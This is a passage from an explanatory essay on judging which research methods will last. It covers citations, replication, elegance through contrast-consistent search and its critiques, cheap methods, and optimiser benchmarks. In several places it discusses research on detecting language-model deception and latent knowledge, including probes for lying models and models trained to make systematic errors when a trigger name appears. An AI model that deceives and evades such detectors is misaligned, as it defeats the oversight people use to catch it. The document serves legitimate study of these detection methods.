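Among accepted papers, reviewers' confidence in their own reviews predicted citations better (a correlation of 0.25) than their answers about whether the work might have a major impact (0.16). Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers, which would fit Raff's finding that readable papers were easier to replicate.

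Rejection is weak evidence against a method. The most cited paper that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 has more citations than all but two of the papers accepted that year.

*ReviewGuard* (Rasool, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports higher correlations between review scores and citations: 0.18 for accepted papers and 0.49 for papers that one venue rejected and another later published. Each sample contained only the 1,000 most cited papers in its category, so the figures may not hold for ordinary submissions. The 0.49 is also hard to reconcile with the study's average review scores, which were 5.3 out of 10 for the most cited tenth of the rejected papers and 5.1 for the least cited tenth.

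### Do review scores predict a change of direction?

Besides citations, influence can be measured by whether a paper sent later research in a new direction. In *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Fan Huang (2026) asked whether ICLR's reviewers had recognised such papers among 36,113 submissions from 2017 to 2025.

To measure this "disruptiveness", a program follows random paths through the network of citations and learns two lists of numbers for each paper. One list, p, represents the paper's position relative to the work it builds on, and the other, f, its position relative to the work that builds on it. The score is

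disruptiveness = 1 − cos(f, p)

where the cosine is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction. A paper scores low if later work stays close to what came before, and high if later work goes elsewhere.

The correlation between average review score and disruptiveness was −0.003. Accepted papers had an average disruptiveness of 0.760 and rejected papers 0.762.

This evidence against reviewers is weaker than it looks. The network contains only citations between ICLR submissions, so the measure misses influence outside the conference. Huang could not find 23% of the papers in the citation database, and most of the missing ones were recent or rejected. The program could calculate a score for only 62% of submissions.

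The disruptiveness measure also gives low scores to some important work. One prize-winning 2021 paper on diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators, scored in the bottom 27% because later papers stayed close to its predecessors. A researcher looking for a dependable method might want such a paper. The measure identified the most cited 2% of papers fairly well, but that is a limited check because disruptiveness and citation counts come from the same citation network. If disruptiveness has little to do with durable usefulness, reviewers who fail to predict disruptiveness could still be good at recognising useful methods.

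### Do replicable findings get more citations?

Even after a few years, a method's citation count may not show whether its results hold up. *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) compared citations with the results of three large replication projects and found that the papers that failed to replicate had received more citations. The sample was 80 papers, with 18 from economics, 21 from the journals *Nature* and *Science*, and 41 from psychology.

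Papers that failed to replicate received an average of 153 more citations than papers that replicated, or about 16 more a year. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy wrote that replicable papers "are cited 153 times less", meaning 153 fewer citations. UC San Diego's *A New Replication Crisis* repeated the phrase, and Horizons' *Non-replicable work is gaining more citations* misreported the difference as a ratio, "over 150 times more often". Big Think's *Studies likely to be wrong have 153 more citations* reported it correctly.

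The gap did not close after the replication projects published their results. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy read later papers that cited the failed findings, and only 12% of those citations acknowledged the failure. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* argues that scientists choose citations mainly to persuade readers of the value of their own work, which is one possible explanation.

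Later evidence is somewhat more encouraging. *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023) followed 228 papers that had failed to replicate and estimated that a published failure was associated with an average 14% fall in citations, an effect that grew over time. But a widely cited method would still look popular after losing 14% of its citations.

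### Raff's reanalysis

In *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?*, Raff (2022) challenged Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's finding that non-replicable papers get more citations. Raff mainly objected to their use of a Poisson model, which assumes that the variance equals the mean. In Raff's copy of the data, the mean was 438 citations and the variance was 504,639. Under a Poisson model with that mean, nearly all papers would have between about 375 and 500 citations. The actual standard deviation was about 710, because a few papers had enormous counts. Ignoring this extra variation makes the margins of error far too small.

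That criticism is only partly fair. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy used robust standard errors, which allow for a larger variance than the Poisson model assumes. Their estimate may still depend heavily on a few very popular papers, since the sample had only 80 papers and a Poisson regression gives the popular ones a lot of influence.

Raff also could not work out why they had analysed 80 papers when their data contained 139. According to their methods section, they included only papers where experts had bet beforehand on whether the findings would replicate, which excluded 59 of the 100 psychology papers.

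None of the simple models Raff ran on the larger dataset showed a citation advantage for papers that failed to replicate. Google Scholar citation counts had no clear relationship with replication, while Semantic Scholar counts were higher for papers that replicated. However, these models pooled all the fields, whereas Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had allowed each replication project its own average.

Raff then built a better model, which predicts the citations a paper receives in each of its first ten years. It starts with a basic yearly rate, μ:

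log μ = b + β × (1 if the paper replicated, 0 if not)

Each field has its own b, because citation rates differ between fields, and its own β, which shows whether replicable papers get more citations in that field. The model is hierarchical, meaning it assumes the β values come from a common distribution, so data from other fields can help estimate β for a field with few papers.

Next, the model lets the rate change over time:

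rate in year t = μ × g^max(t − d, 0)

Here d is the delay before the rate starts to change, and g is the yearly growth factor, which is below 1 for papers that fade. The model assigns each paper one of a shared set of delay and growth patterns, and estimates how common each pattern is separately for papers that replicated and papers that did not.

Finally, the model compares these rates with the actual counts using a negative binomial distribution, whose variance is μ + μ²/φ. The parameter φ lets the variance be much larger than the mean, μ. The model also allows for extra years with no citations, since some papers go unnoticed at first.

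Raff found no clear relationship between replication and citations in psychology, economics or social science, whichever citation database supplied the counts. In medicine, replicable papers received more citations. In a separate analysis, the machine learning papers that Raff had reproduced for the 2019 study also received more citations. Machine learning papers with public code had more citations too.

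The causation in the machine learning result may be reversed, since lecture notes on some of the popular methods may have helped Raff reproduce them. The two positive results may also be less certain than they appear. The model has no baseline for each individual paper, so it counts ten good years for one famous paper almost as ten separate pieces of evidence.

On the three original fields, Raff's analysis is the stronger of the two. It handles the skewed counts better, uses more of the psychology replications, and gives the same answer with citation counts from two sources. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy themselves report that the gap is small and not statistically significant in psychology alone. But Raff's analysis includes only 18 papers from economics and 21 from *Nature* and *Science*, so it could easily have missed a real difference in those fields. The claim that failed findings attract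 more citations is therefore doubtful, but neither analysis gives a reason to trust a social science finding more because it is highly cited.

### A larger check in psychology and neuroscience

In *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators*, Dougherty and Horne (2022) studied citations and journal prestige, which they measured by impact factor. A journal's impact factor is roughly the average number of citations its recent articles receive.

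Dougherty and Horne's first dataset contained 45,144 articles. A program had recalculated the statistical results in each one and flagged errors that changed whether a result counted as significant. About 12.6% of the articles had at least one such error, and these averaged 52 citations, against 47 for the rest. After adjusting for differences such as year and subject area, they found that citations did not predict the error rate. The rate did fall with journal prestige, from about four errors per 100 tests in the lowest-ranked journals to just under two in the highest, but nearly all of the drop was among lower-ranked journals.

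The second dataset contained 190 replication attempts, of which 80 succeeded. Citations did not predict success, and there was weak evidence that findings from more prestigious journals were less likely to replicate. These attempts include the psychology project used both by Raff and by Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, so the three studies are not independent.

All of this concerns whether a finding is sound, which is only part of whether a method stays useful. Many of the people who cite a highly cited machine learning method have also run it, so it may have passed a test that a psychology finding has not. Someone assessing an older method can look for citing papers that used it on new models and compared it with a simple baseline, because ten of those are better evidence than several hundred passing mentions.

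Citation counts are almost no help in judging whether a new method will last, because in Raff's model most citation patterns begin to diverge only about two years after publication.

### When there is no venue

Much alignment research appears first, and sometimes only, on company websites or on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Company posts go through whatever internal review the company requires, which outsiders usually cannot see, and readers vote on forum posts.

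Forum votes could be a better or worse guide to lasting work than conference reviews. A conference would send a paper to three or four reviewers, while hundreds of readers may vote on a forum post, and many of them work on closely related problems. But forum readers choose what to open and can vote on a post without finishing it, whereas conference reviewers have to read the papers they receive. Forum readers can also see who wrote a post and how others have voted, while NeurIPS hides authors' names from reviewers. Most votes arrive before anyone has had time to try the method.

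LessWrong has a second vote that partly addresses the last problem. Every winter since 2019, its members have nominated, reviewed and voted on posts from the previous year. By then a post is roughly one to two years old, and some voters may have used its ideas in their own work.

Comparing the two votes would show how well a post's early popularity predicts the community's later opinion, but the result would need careful interpretation. Members are more likely to nominate posts they remember, and more people will have read a post that was popular at first. Many of the same people take part in both votes, so agreement between the votes might reflect shared tastes. The posts that reach the final vote are also a select group, which would reduce the correlation, as at NeurIPS.

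Even a perfect match would not show that the method works, because members vote on essays and arguments as well as experiments, and they may value a post for starting a useful discussion. Someone deciding whether to build on a method from an older post will probably learn more from the written reviews than from either score, especially if a reviewer has tried the method.

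## Is elegance evidence that a method works?

A month-old method has few citations, but anyone who reads the paper can judge whether the idea is elegant. Mathematical content alone is a poor guide, since Raff reproduced theoretical papers and papers full of equations less often than others. Elegance usually means something else, though, and researchers use the word for at least four qualities:

- Few assumptions: the method needs little to be true of the model, or little from the user, such as labelled examples.
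- Few adjustable parts: there are few settings to tune and few numbers to learn.
- A unifying mathematical idea: the procedure follows from one general principle. Sparse autoencoders owed some of their appeal to this.
- A pleasing demonstration: a single example shows the method doing something striking.

A method can have a short formula, few parameters or a striking demonstration without having the other two. A linear probe has a one-line formula but often has thousands of weights. A very complicated method can produce a striking demonstration, which by itself proves only that the method worked once.

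### The case for simplicity

The clearest argument that simplicity is evidence comes from overfitting. A classifier overfits when it matches quirks of its training examples that don't recur in new ones. Suppose a researcher chooses among M classifiers by trying them on n labelled examples. A standard result in statistics guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every one of them satisfies

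true error ≤ error on the examples + √[(ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 7 percentage points if M is 1,000. If M is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, it is 59 points, so a classifier that made no mistakes on the examples could still do worse than a coin toss on new ones.

This is a good reason to prefer few adjustable parts, but it lends little support to the other three qualities. Simplicity also can't be measured just by counting weights, because language models have billions of them and generalise far better than this formula would suggest. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) instead treats a set of answers as simple if a pretrained language model already assigns it high probability, which nobody can judge by looking at a formula.

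A broader argument appeals to what scientists value. *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, by the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, lists accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness as "standard criteria for evaluating the adequacy of a theory". Kuhn didn't think these criteria settled every dispute, partly because people apply them differently. For example, whether Copernicus's Sun-centred astronomy was simpler than Ptolemy's Earth-centred system depends on what simplicity means. Copernicus's system needed less machinery to explain the general pattern of the planets' movements, but calculating a planet's position took no less work.

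In *Realism and the Epistemic Objectivity of Science*, Sankey objects that Kuhn's values have no epistemic grounding. Scientists may agree to value simplicity, but their agreement doesn't show that simple theories are more often true.

### Two critics of beauty in science

In *Beauty and Revolution in Science* (1996), the philosopher James McAllister argues that scientists come to find a property beautiful because successful theories have had it. Astronomers had built their models from uniform circular motion since antiquity, and many disliked Kepler's ellipses. But the ellipses predicted the planets' positions better, and astronomers' tastes eventually changed. If McAllister is right, a sense of elegance lags behind the evidence and is least reliable when a field needs something new.

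If researchers' taste is shaped by past successes, it roughly reflects what has worked, so it is evidence that a new method will work when the new problem resembles the old ones. Machine learning researchers may have developed their preference for general methods that exploit more computation this way, a preference Richard Sutton has defended. Alignment researchers have few methods with long records to learn from, so their taste probably comes from mathematics, physics and mainstream machine learning. It's not clear how well that taste transfers to a problem like detecting deception.

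The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argues in *Lost in Math* (2018) that particle physicists went wrong by using beauty to judge theories. Many favoured supersymmetry, which gives every known particle a heavier partner, partly because it was mathematically elegant and partly because it was "natural", meaning that it did not need finely tuned numbers. They expected the Large Hadron Collider to find some of the partners, but it had found none by the time Hossenfelder wrote the book.

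A defender of elegance can answer that listing elegant theories that failed is no better evidence than listing ones that succeeded. Paul Dirac's equation for the electron, a favourite example of mathematical beauty, led to the prediction of antimatter. In 1974 Mary Gaillard and Benjamin Lee estimated the mass of the charm quark before experimenters found it, using an argument that physicists often cite as a success for naturalness. Neither side has counted how often elegant and inelegant theories turned out to be right.

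Hossenfelder's complaint is strongest where experiments are slow or impossible, because researchers there can follow their taste for decades without being corrected. Alignment researchers can usually test a new method on a real model within days or weeks, so they can reasonably let elegance influence what they try first, as long as they run the test.

### Contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is one example. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* to find out what a model "knows" even when its output is false. A model trained to imitate people may repeat their mistakes, and one trained to please them may make mistakes they can't spot. Human labels would contain the same mistakes, so the team looked for a method that used no labels.

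Contrast-Consistent Search starts from the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. For each yes-or-no question, the researcher writes a statement x+ that answers yes and a statement x− that answers no. For example, "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No" form a contrast pair. The researcher then runs the model on both statements and records its activations.

The most obvious difference between the two sets of activations is that one comes from texts ending in "Yes" and the other from texts ending in "No". To remove it, the researcher subtracts the average of the "Yes" group from each of its members, and does the same for the "No" group. A linear probe then turns each set of activations into a number p between 0 and 1, which is supposed to be the probability that the statement is true. Training adjusts the probe's weights to minimise the average, over all the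 questions, of

[p(x+) − (1 − p(x−))]² + min{p(x+), p(x−)}²

The first term measures consistency. It is zero when p(x+) and p(x−) add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. On its own, it has the useless solution of giving every statement a probability of 0.5.

The second term measures confidence. It is zero when at least one of the two probabilities is zero, and a probe that always gives 0.5 gets a penalty of 0.25 per question. This term alone also has a useless solution, calling every statement false, but the first term rules that out with a penalty of 1. The total is zero only if one statement in each pair gets 1 and the other gets 0. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 comes close, with a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

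To answer a question, the researcher averages p(x+) and 1 − p(x−), and takes a result above 0.5 as one answer and a result below 0.5 as the other. The formula doesn't determine which side means "yes". Burns and colleagues tried both assignments and kept the more accurate one, so their evaluation used labels for that one choice, though they also described a way to make it without labels in principle.

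CCS appeared to be elegant in all four ways. It needed no labels, the two terms in its loss had no weighting to tune, and it followed from the laws of probability. It also had a good demonstration. The team put questions with wrong answers at the start of the prompt to try to make models answer wrongly. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of a CCS probe on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

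The rest of the evidence was more modest. Over ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one answer. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Most of the models answered about as accurately with the misleading prompts as without them, so the demonstration rested mainly on UnifiedQA.

### Why the formula does not single out truth

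Burns and colleagues expected the probe to find truth because they thought few other features in a language model were likely to be consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the formula can't justify that expectation.

Take any property that splits the questions into two groups, and let h be 1 for questions that have it and 0 for the rest. Now consider a probe with p(x+) = h and p(x−) = 1 − h. The consistency term is

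[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

The confidence term is the square of the smaller of h and 1 − h. One of those is always 0, so this term is 0 too. The average used to answer the question is [h + (1 − (1 − h))] / 2 = h, so the probe's "answers" are just the values of the property.

Here are four invented questions, with one probe that tracks the true answer and another that tracks whether the question mentions an animal.

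| Question | True answer | Truth probe: p(x+), p(x−) | Animal probe: p(x+), p(x−) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the Sun a star? | Yes | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Can penguins fly? | No | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Do spiders have eight legs? | Yes | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Is Paris in Spain? | No | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

For the penguin question, the animal probe's loss is [1 − (1 − 0)]² + min{1, 0}² = 0. Both probes have zero loss in every row. But the animal probe is right about only two of the four questions, and swapping its yes and no doesn't help. There are 16 ways to split four questions into yes and no, and each has a probe with zero loss. Zero loss is as likely with the animal probe as with the truth probe, so as evidence for truth it has a likelihood ratio of 1.

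The argument about overfitting doesn't apply to CCS. It limits how far the true error can exceed the error on labelled examples, and CCS has no labels to measure that error with. The correct answer to the first question alone would have ruled out the animal probe or, if yes and no were swapped, its mirror image.

The proof shows that the bad probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them. The animal probe can't just detect animals, because it would then give the same number to both statements in a pair. It has to detect whether an animal appears with the answer "Yes" or no animal appears with the answer "No". A linear probe can do that only if this combination corresponds to a direction in the activations. Truth is also a combination, since a statement is true when its "Yes" or "No" matches the facts. The direction that training finds therefore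 depends on the model and the data, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments.

### Banana, shed and Alice

The team, at Google DeepMind, had hoped to build a deception detector on CCS. For their simplest test, they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews, then trained probes to classify each review as positive or negative. On Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, the probes did well with ordinary prompts, but their accuracy on the reviews fell to chance when the words were added. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, instead told "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy.

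Nobody would put those words in a real dataset, so the next test used a character's opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews and added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion and not the content of the review. In one model trained to follow instructions, the effect was equally clear only when Alice repeated her opinion several times.

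The team then stopped stating Alice's opinion of the text and only implied it through examples in the prompt. The task was to classify texts by topic, and the examples showed Alice answering correctly except when the topic was a company, because Alice disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes still gave Alice's wrong answer about companies, while doing well on other topics.

These results don't prove that the probes detect Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe could succeed in the film review test by checking whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matched the word at the end of the prompt. But such a probe wouldn't be detecting truth either.

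The researchers also compared three reasonable prompts, with no added distraction, on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The probes were more accurate when the prompt told the model to interpret questions literally. A user without labels could not have known which prompt to choose.

A much simpler method, principal component analysis (PCA), also gave similar answers. PCA finds the direction along which data vary most. Burns and colleagues had themselves applied it to the difference between the two sets of activations in each pair, without the consistency formula. Farquhar and colleagues cite Scott Emmons's calculation that this was 97–98% as effective as CCS in the original experiments. A careful reader could have noticed in 2022 that the formula added very little.

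Farquhar and colleagues doubt one reply to the critique, which is that only a few features of a real model may look like knowledge, so a researcher could find them all and check each one. A model that predicts internet text has a use for the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people, and each set of beliefs could be as consistent as the model's own. Farquhar and colleagues also expect methods with further consistency conditions to have the same problem, although this is a conjecture and not part of the proof.

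### Where the method stands now

*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) later explained why CCS often gets the right answer anyway. It removed each term of the formula in turn, on five datasets where CCS works well with the model Llama-2-7b. The figures are average accuracies in per cent.

| Dataset | Both terms | Confidence only | Consistency only |
|---|---|---|---|
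| Comparisons | 100 | 100 | 66 |
| Spanish–English translations | 99 | 96 | 64 |
| Cities and countries | 99 | 98 | 70 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 | 94 | 67 |
| IMDb film reviews | 87 | 81 | 60 |

The consistency term, which expresses the logical idea, contributes little except on the film reviews. CCS's results come mostly from the confidence term, which was included to exclude a trivial solution. A probe can only give probabilities near 0 or 1 if its scores are far from zero, so this term favours directions along which the activations vary a lot. CCS therefore finds truth when truth is the most prominent difference within the pairs.

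Schouten and Bloem also found a neater version of the method. They look for the direction θ that minimises

Σ[θ·(x⁺ + x⁻)]² / Σ[(θ·x⁺)² + (θ·x⁻)²]

where x⁺ and x⁻ now stand for the activations of the two statements, after subtracting the averages. The ratio is zero if the two scores in every pair are equal and opposite. Standard linear algebra solves this exactly, so the result no longer depends on random starting weights.

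The new formula was about as accurate as the old one. On COPA, a dataset about causes and effects, the direction ranked first by a closely related version of the formula tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant. The direction ranked second predicted the correct answer 70% of the time. The new formula is more elegant than the old one but no more specific to truth, though it can help a researcher notice that a dataset contains more than one contrast.

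CCS has mostly done poorly in tests on newer models. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested it and several rival methods on Llama 3.1 in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points when the prompt for a school maths problem included a character agreeing with one of the solutions. Extra punctuation lowered most methods' scores by less than five points. On statements by politicians and public figures, nearly all the methods followed political leaning more closely than factual accuracy, even when the prompt was about accuracy. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed, because people most need these methods when they have no labels to check the results against.

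CCS also did badly in *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which compared 16 ways to detect false statements in models' answers. A detector scores 100 if it ranks every false answer above every correct one and 50 if it guesses. On Llama-3.2-3B, CCS had the lowest score, 56.67, while MIND, another method that needs no human labels, scored 75.45. The test is somewhat unfair, because a model can give a false answer without "knowing" that it is false.

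The broader idea has had more success. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), Wen, Ankner and colleagues, including Collin Burns, search for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. Training on these labels worked as well as training on correct ones for TruthfulQA and for checking maths solutions. The method did no better than chance when the "right" answer was an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun, so it is limited by the same dependence on prominence as CCS.

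*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues) reports trouble reproducing this method. With the released code and settings that the original team confirmed, label accuracy on one dataset rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. The paper also notes that the consistency check for TruthfulQA used the correct labels to decide which answers had to agree, so one obvious answer could reveal the others. A simpler procedure feeds the model's own answers back to it as examples and makes them consistent. It closed 83–100% of the gap between prompting with no examples and prompting with many correct ones.

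Other researchers are still extending CCS. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) builds on its framework, and *Logic-Regularized Verifier Elicits Reasoning from LLMs* (2026) adds conditions for problems with several attempted solutions, such as requiring that solutions with the same final answer get the same verdict. Extra conditions can exclude an animal probe, but the opinions of a consistent character could still satisfy them all.

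*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a study of truth probes in a controlled deception game, offers a remedy for probes that fail when a model deceives. The remedy requires labelled examples of deception, which developers may not have for a model they haven't yet caught deceiving, so the original problem remains open.

### Which kind of elegance helped

The unifying mathematical idea behind Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) made the method look better founded than it was. A good truth detector must be consistent, because a probe that calls a statement and its negation both true has made a mistake. Consistency is therefore useful for rejecting probes, but Burns and colleagues used it to choose one, which works only if few other features are consistent. High accuracy on ordinary datasets couldn't confirm that assumption, because the correct answer was often the most prominent contrast in them.

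CCS also relied on more assumptions than it appeared to. It replaced labels with the assumption that truth would stand out more than anything else in the data. Researchers assessing a similar method can look for such assumptions by checking what else would satisfy its formula and whether a simpler method does as well on the same data.

The contrast pairs have held up better than the formula. Comparing two texts that differ in one word removes a lot of irrelevant variation. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* tested probes on models trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. The best probe was trained on contrast pairs with logistic regression, a standard method that uses labels. Somebody still has to write suitable pairs, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that even CCS needs data with clear positive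 and negative cases.

The simplicity of CCS also made its flaw easy to find. Farquhar and colleagues could substitute an arbitrary property into the formula and see the terms cancel, and they could train 50 probes per experiment because each one was small. They published their critique a year after the original paper. The same mistake could have taken much longer to find in a method with many interacting parts, so a researcher who builds on a simple idea can at least expect to learn fairly soon if it is wrong.

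## Are cheap methods better bets?

CCS probes were cheap as well as simple. A cheap method spreads easily whether or not it is any good, because people can try it without a large grant, so its popularity is a worse guide to its quality. But more people can also test it and should find its faults sooner, so it is more impressive if the method still holds up after a few years.

### How many tests a budget buys

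Suppose researchers will spend a total of B on testing a new method, and each test costs c. They can afford B/c tests. If the method has a fatal flaw, and each test independently has a probability d of catching it, the chance that the flaw survives them all is

(1 − d)^(B/c)

With d = 0.2 and enough money for ten tests, the flaw has an 11% chance of going undetected. If each test costs five times as much, the same money pays for only two, and the chance rises to 64%.

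Suppose also that half of all new methods have a fatal flaw and that sound methods pass every test. A method that has passed ten tests then has about a 10% chance of being flawed, compared with 39% for one that has passed two. The likelihood ratio in favor of soundness is about 9 after ten passes and about 1.6 after two.

The evidence here comes from the tests, so being cheap is little reason to trust a month-old method that nobody has tried. But a researcher can find out sooner whether a cheap method works. Someone with six months for a project can recover from learning in the second week that a method doesn't work, but not from learning it in the fifth month. Outside researchers may never test very expensive methods, and Raff failed to reproduce any of the ten papers that needed a computing cluster.

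Real tests are not independent. Different teams often download the same code, run it on the same few open models and compare it with the same baseline, so they can all miss the same flaw. Suppose that 30% of fatal flaws appear only in models larger than any of the testers can afford. If a single test still catches 20% of flaws on average, it must catch two sevenths of the remaining 70%. The chance that a flaw survives ten tests is then

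0.3 + 0.7 × (5/7)^10 ≈ 32%

That is about three times the earlier figure. After two tests the chance is 66%, almost the same as before. A shared blind spot therefore hurts cheap methods most, because their main advantage is that they can be tested more often.

One good test can also do as well as many poor ones. A single test that catches 90% of flaws misses 10%, while ten independent tests that each catch 20% together miss about 11%. But a good test may be hard to build, even for a method that is easy to run. A deception probe takes almost no compute, but a convincing test of it needs examples that are known to be deceptive, which Smith and colleagues argue nobody can yet supply.

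### Ideas that fit the hardware

A method's cost also depends on the machines people have. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title to describe cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than its rivals.

Hooker's main example is the neural network. By the end of the 1980s researchers had most of the necessary algorithms, including backpropagation, which works out how to adjust each weight in a network. But most of the field took about three decades to accept deep networks as promising. The ordinary processors of the time were bad at multiplying large matrices, which is most of what a neural network does. Graphics processors, developed for video games and animation, could do many simple calculations at once. In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognised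 cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two cores and four graphics processors.

Anyone who judged neural networks in 1990 by the computing time they needed would have rejected them. Hooker suspects the same is happening to newer ideas. Capsule networks, for example, an unusual design for recognising images, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips designed for matrix multiplication.

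Hooker acknowledges that the argument has a weakness, because it's hard to know how a losing idea would have done on different hardware. Capsule networks, for example, may just be a worse design. Neural networks eventually succeeded, but nobody has counted the ideas that were badly suited to the hardware of their day and would have failed anyway.

High cost is weak evidence that an idea is wrong, but it can still be a good reason not to build on the idea now. Hooker estimated in 2020 that a new chip takes two to three years and $30–80 million to develop, so a researcher with a six-month project can't wait for one.

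### Methods that improve with more computation

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) gives a different reason to doubt that cheap methods are better bets. He argues from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation have ultimately been the most effective, by a large margin. The program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to build in human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods outperformed methods based on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and in computer vision, networks that learn from data replaced hand-designed features.

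According to Sutton, researchers keep making the mistake of building human knowledge into their systems because they work as if the amount of computation were fixed. Adding that knowledge then looks like the best way to improve a system, and it does help at first. But computation gets cheaper, and far more of it becomes available in slightly more time than a typical research project takes. By then the hand-built method has stopped improving.

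Search and learning won because they kept improving as computation grew. This is a reason to choose methods that improve with more computation, not whichever method uses the most. Suppose one deception detector catches 80% of lies today and would catch 82% with ten times the computation, while another catches 70% today and would catch 90%. A small test now would favour the first. A researcher who wants a method to last should also test both with two or three different amounts of computation and see which one improves faster.

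The examples Sutton chose come from problems where success is easy to recognise. A chess program wins or loses, so extra computation goes towards the right goal. CCS had no such measure. More computation would have found probes with a lower loss, but the animal probe already has a loss of zero. The bitter lesson is therefore a better guide for alignment methods whose score can be trusted than for methods like CCS.

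Hooker doubted in 2020 that building ever larger networks was a sustainable approach, citing an image classifier whose accuracy rose only from 78.8% to 80% when its size nearly doubled. Language models have since improved greatly with scale, which supports Sutton on this point. But the two arguments are compatible, because neural networks could use so much computation only once suitable chips made it cheap.

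### Do gains in small tests last?

Research on optimisers shows how misleading tests that use little compute can be. Most language model developers have used the optimiser AdamW, which adjusts each weight separately. Many papers have claimed that a new optimiser trains models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten of these alternatives on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters.

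They tuned every optimiser, including AdamW. On the smaller models they changed one setting at a time until no change helped, and then used the pattern to predict good settings for the largest. They measured the speedup as

speedup = text AdamW needs ÷ text the new optimiser needs

where both must reach the same error in predicting held-out text.

No optimiser was more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The best ones were 1.4 times as fast on models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. At the larger size, Muon, a leading new optimiser that treats each layer's weights as a matrix, no longer did better than AdamW on practical tests. It averaged 67.0% over ten of them, against 67.2% for AdamW.

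Many of the larger claimed speedups came from comparisons with a weak baseline. Wen and colleagues list seven earlier papers that had used AdamW with settings from the GPT-3 recipe, and found that changing only the learning rate could make a small model train up to twice as fast, a gain as large as most of the claimed improvements. Because they share a badly tuned baseline, the seven papers are much weaker evidence than seven independent tests. SOAP, another matrix-based optimiser, was one of the few whose creators had tuned the baseline separately, and their claimed speedup of 1.4 times was among the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured.

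Hardware may have affected the ranking too. In a benchmark by Semenov and colleagues, two other optimisers beat Muon. Wen and colleagues think this was largely because Semenov's team had fewer chips and so processed less text at each training step, which favours optimisers that average out noise.

Within months, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) revisited this result in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*. They suspected that the advantage over AdamW had shrunk because of poor settings on the larger models. They tuned each optimiser on a small model, then used explicit rules to adjust the learning rate and weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights) for larger ones. With these rules, Muon, SOAP and a third optimiser stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When the settings weren't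 adjusted for model size, the advantage quickly disappeared.

Both findings depend on very small differences in error. Qiu and colleagues note that a 2% change in a model's prediction error can correspond to a 40% change in the computation needed to reach that error, so slightly bad settings can hide a real speedup or make a method look faster than it is.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the lead author of the first study, supports a middle position. It again reports a gain of about 10% for ordinary Muon at 1.2 billion parameters, but a gain of 20–30% for a version that keeps the overall size of each weight matrix fixed.

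The new optimisers have done well in larger runs, although the first study predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), Khona, Vavre and colleagues at NVIDIA trained models of up to 72 billion parameters, of which 8 billion are active at a time, and both Muon and SOAP consistently beat AdamW. The Chinese company DeepSeek used Muon for most parts of the model described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a refined version of Muon that also worked in models from two other developers. Somebody who chose Muon because of small, cheap experiments would have picked a method that lasted, though probably not one that was twice as fast.

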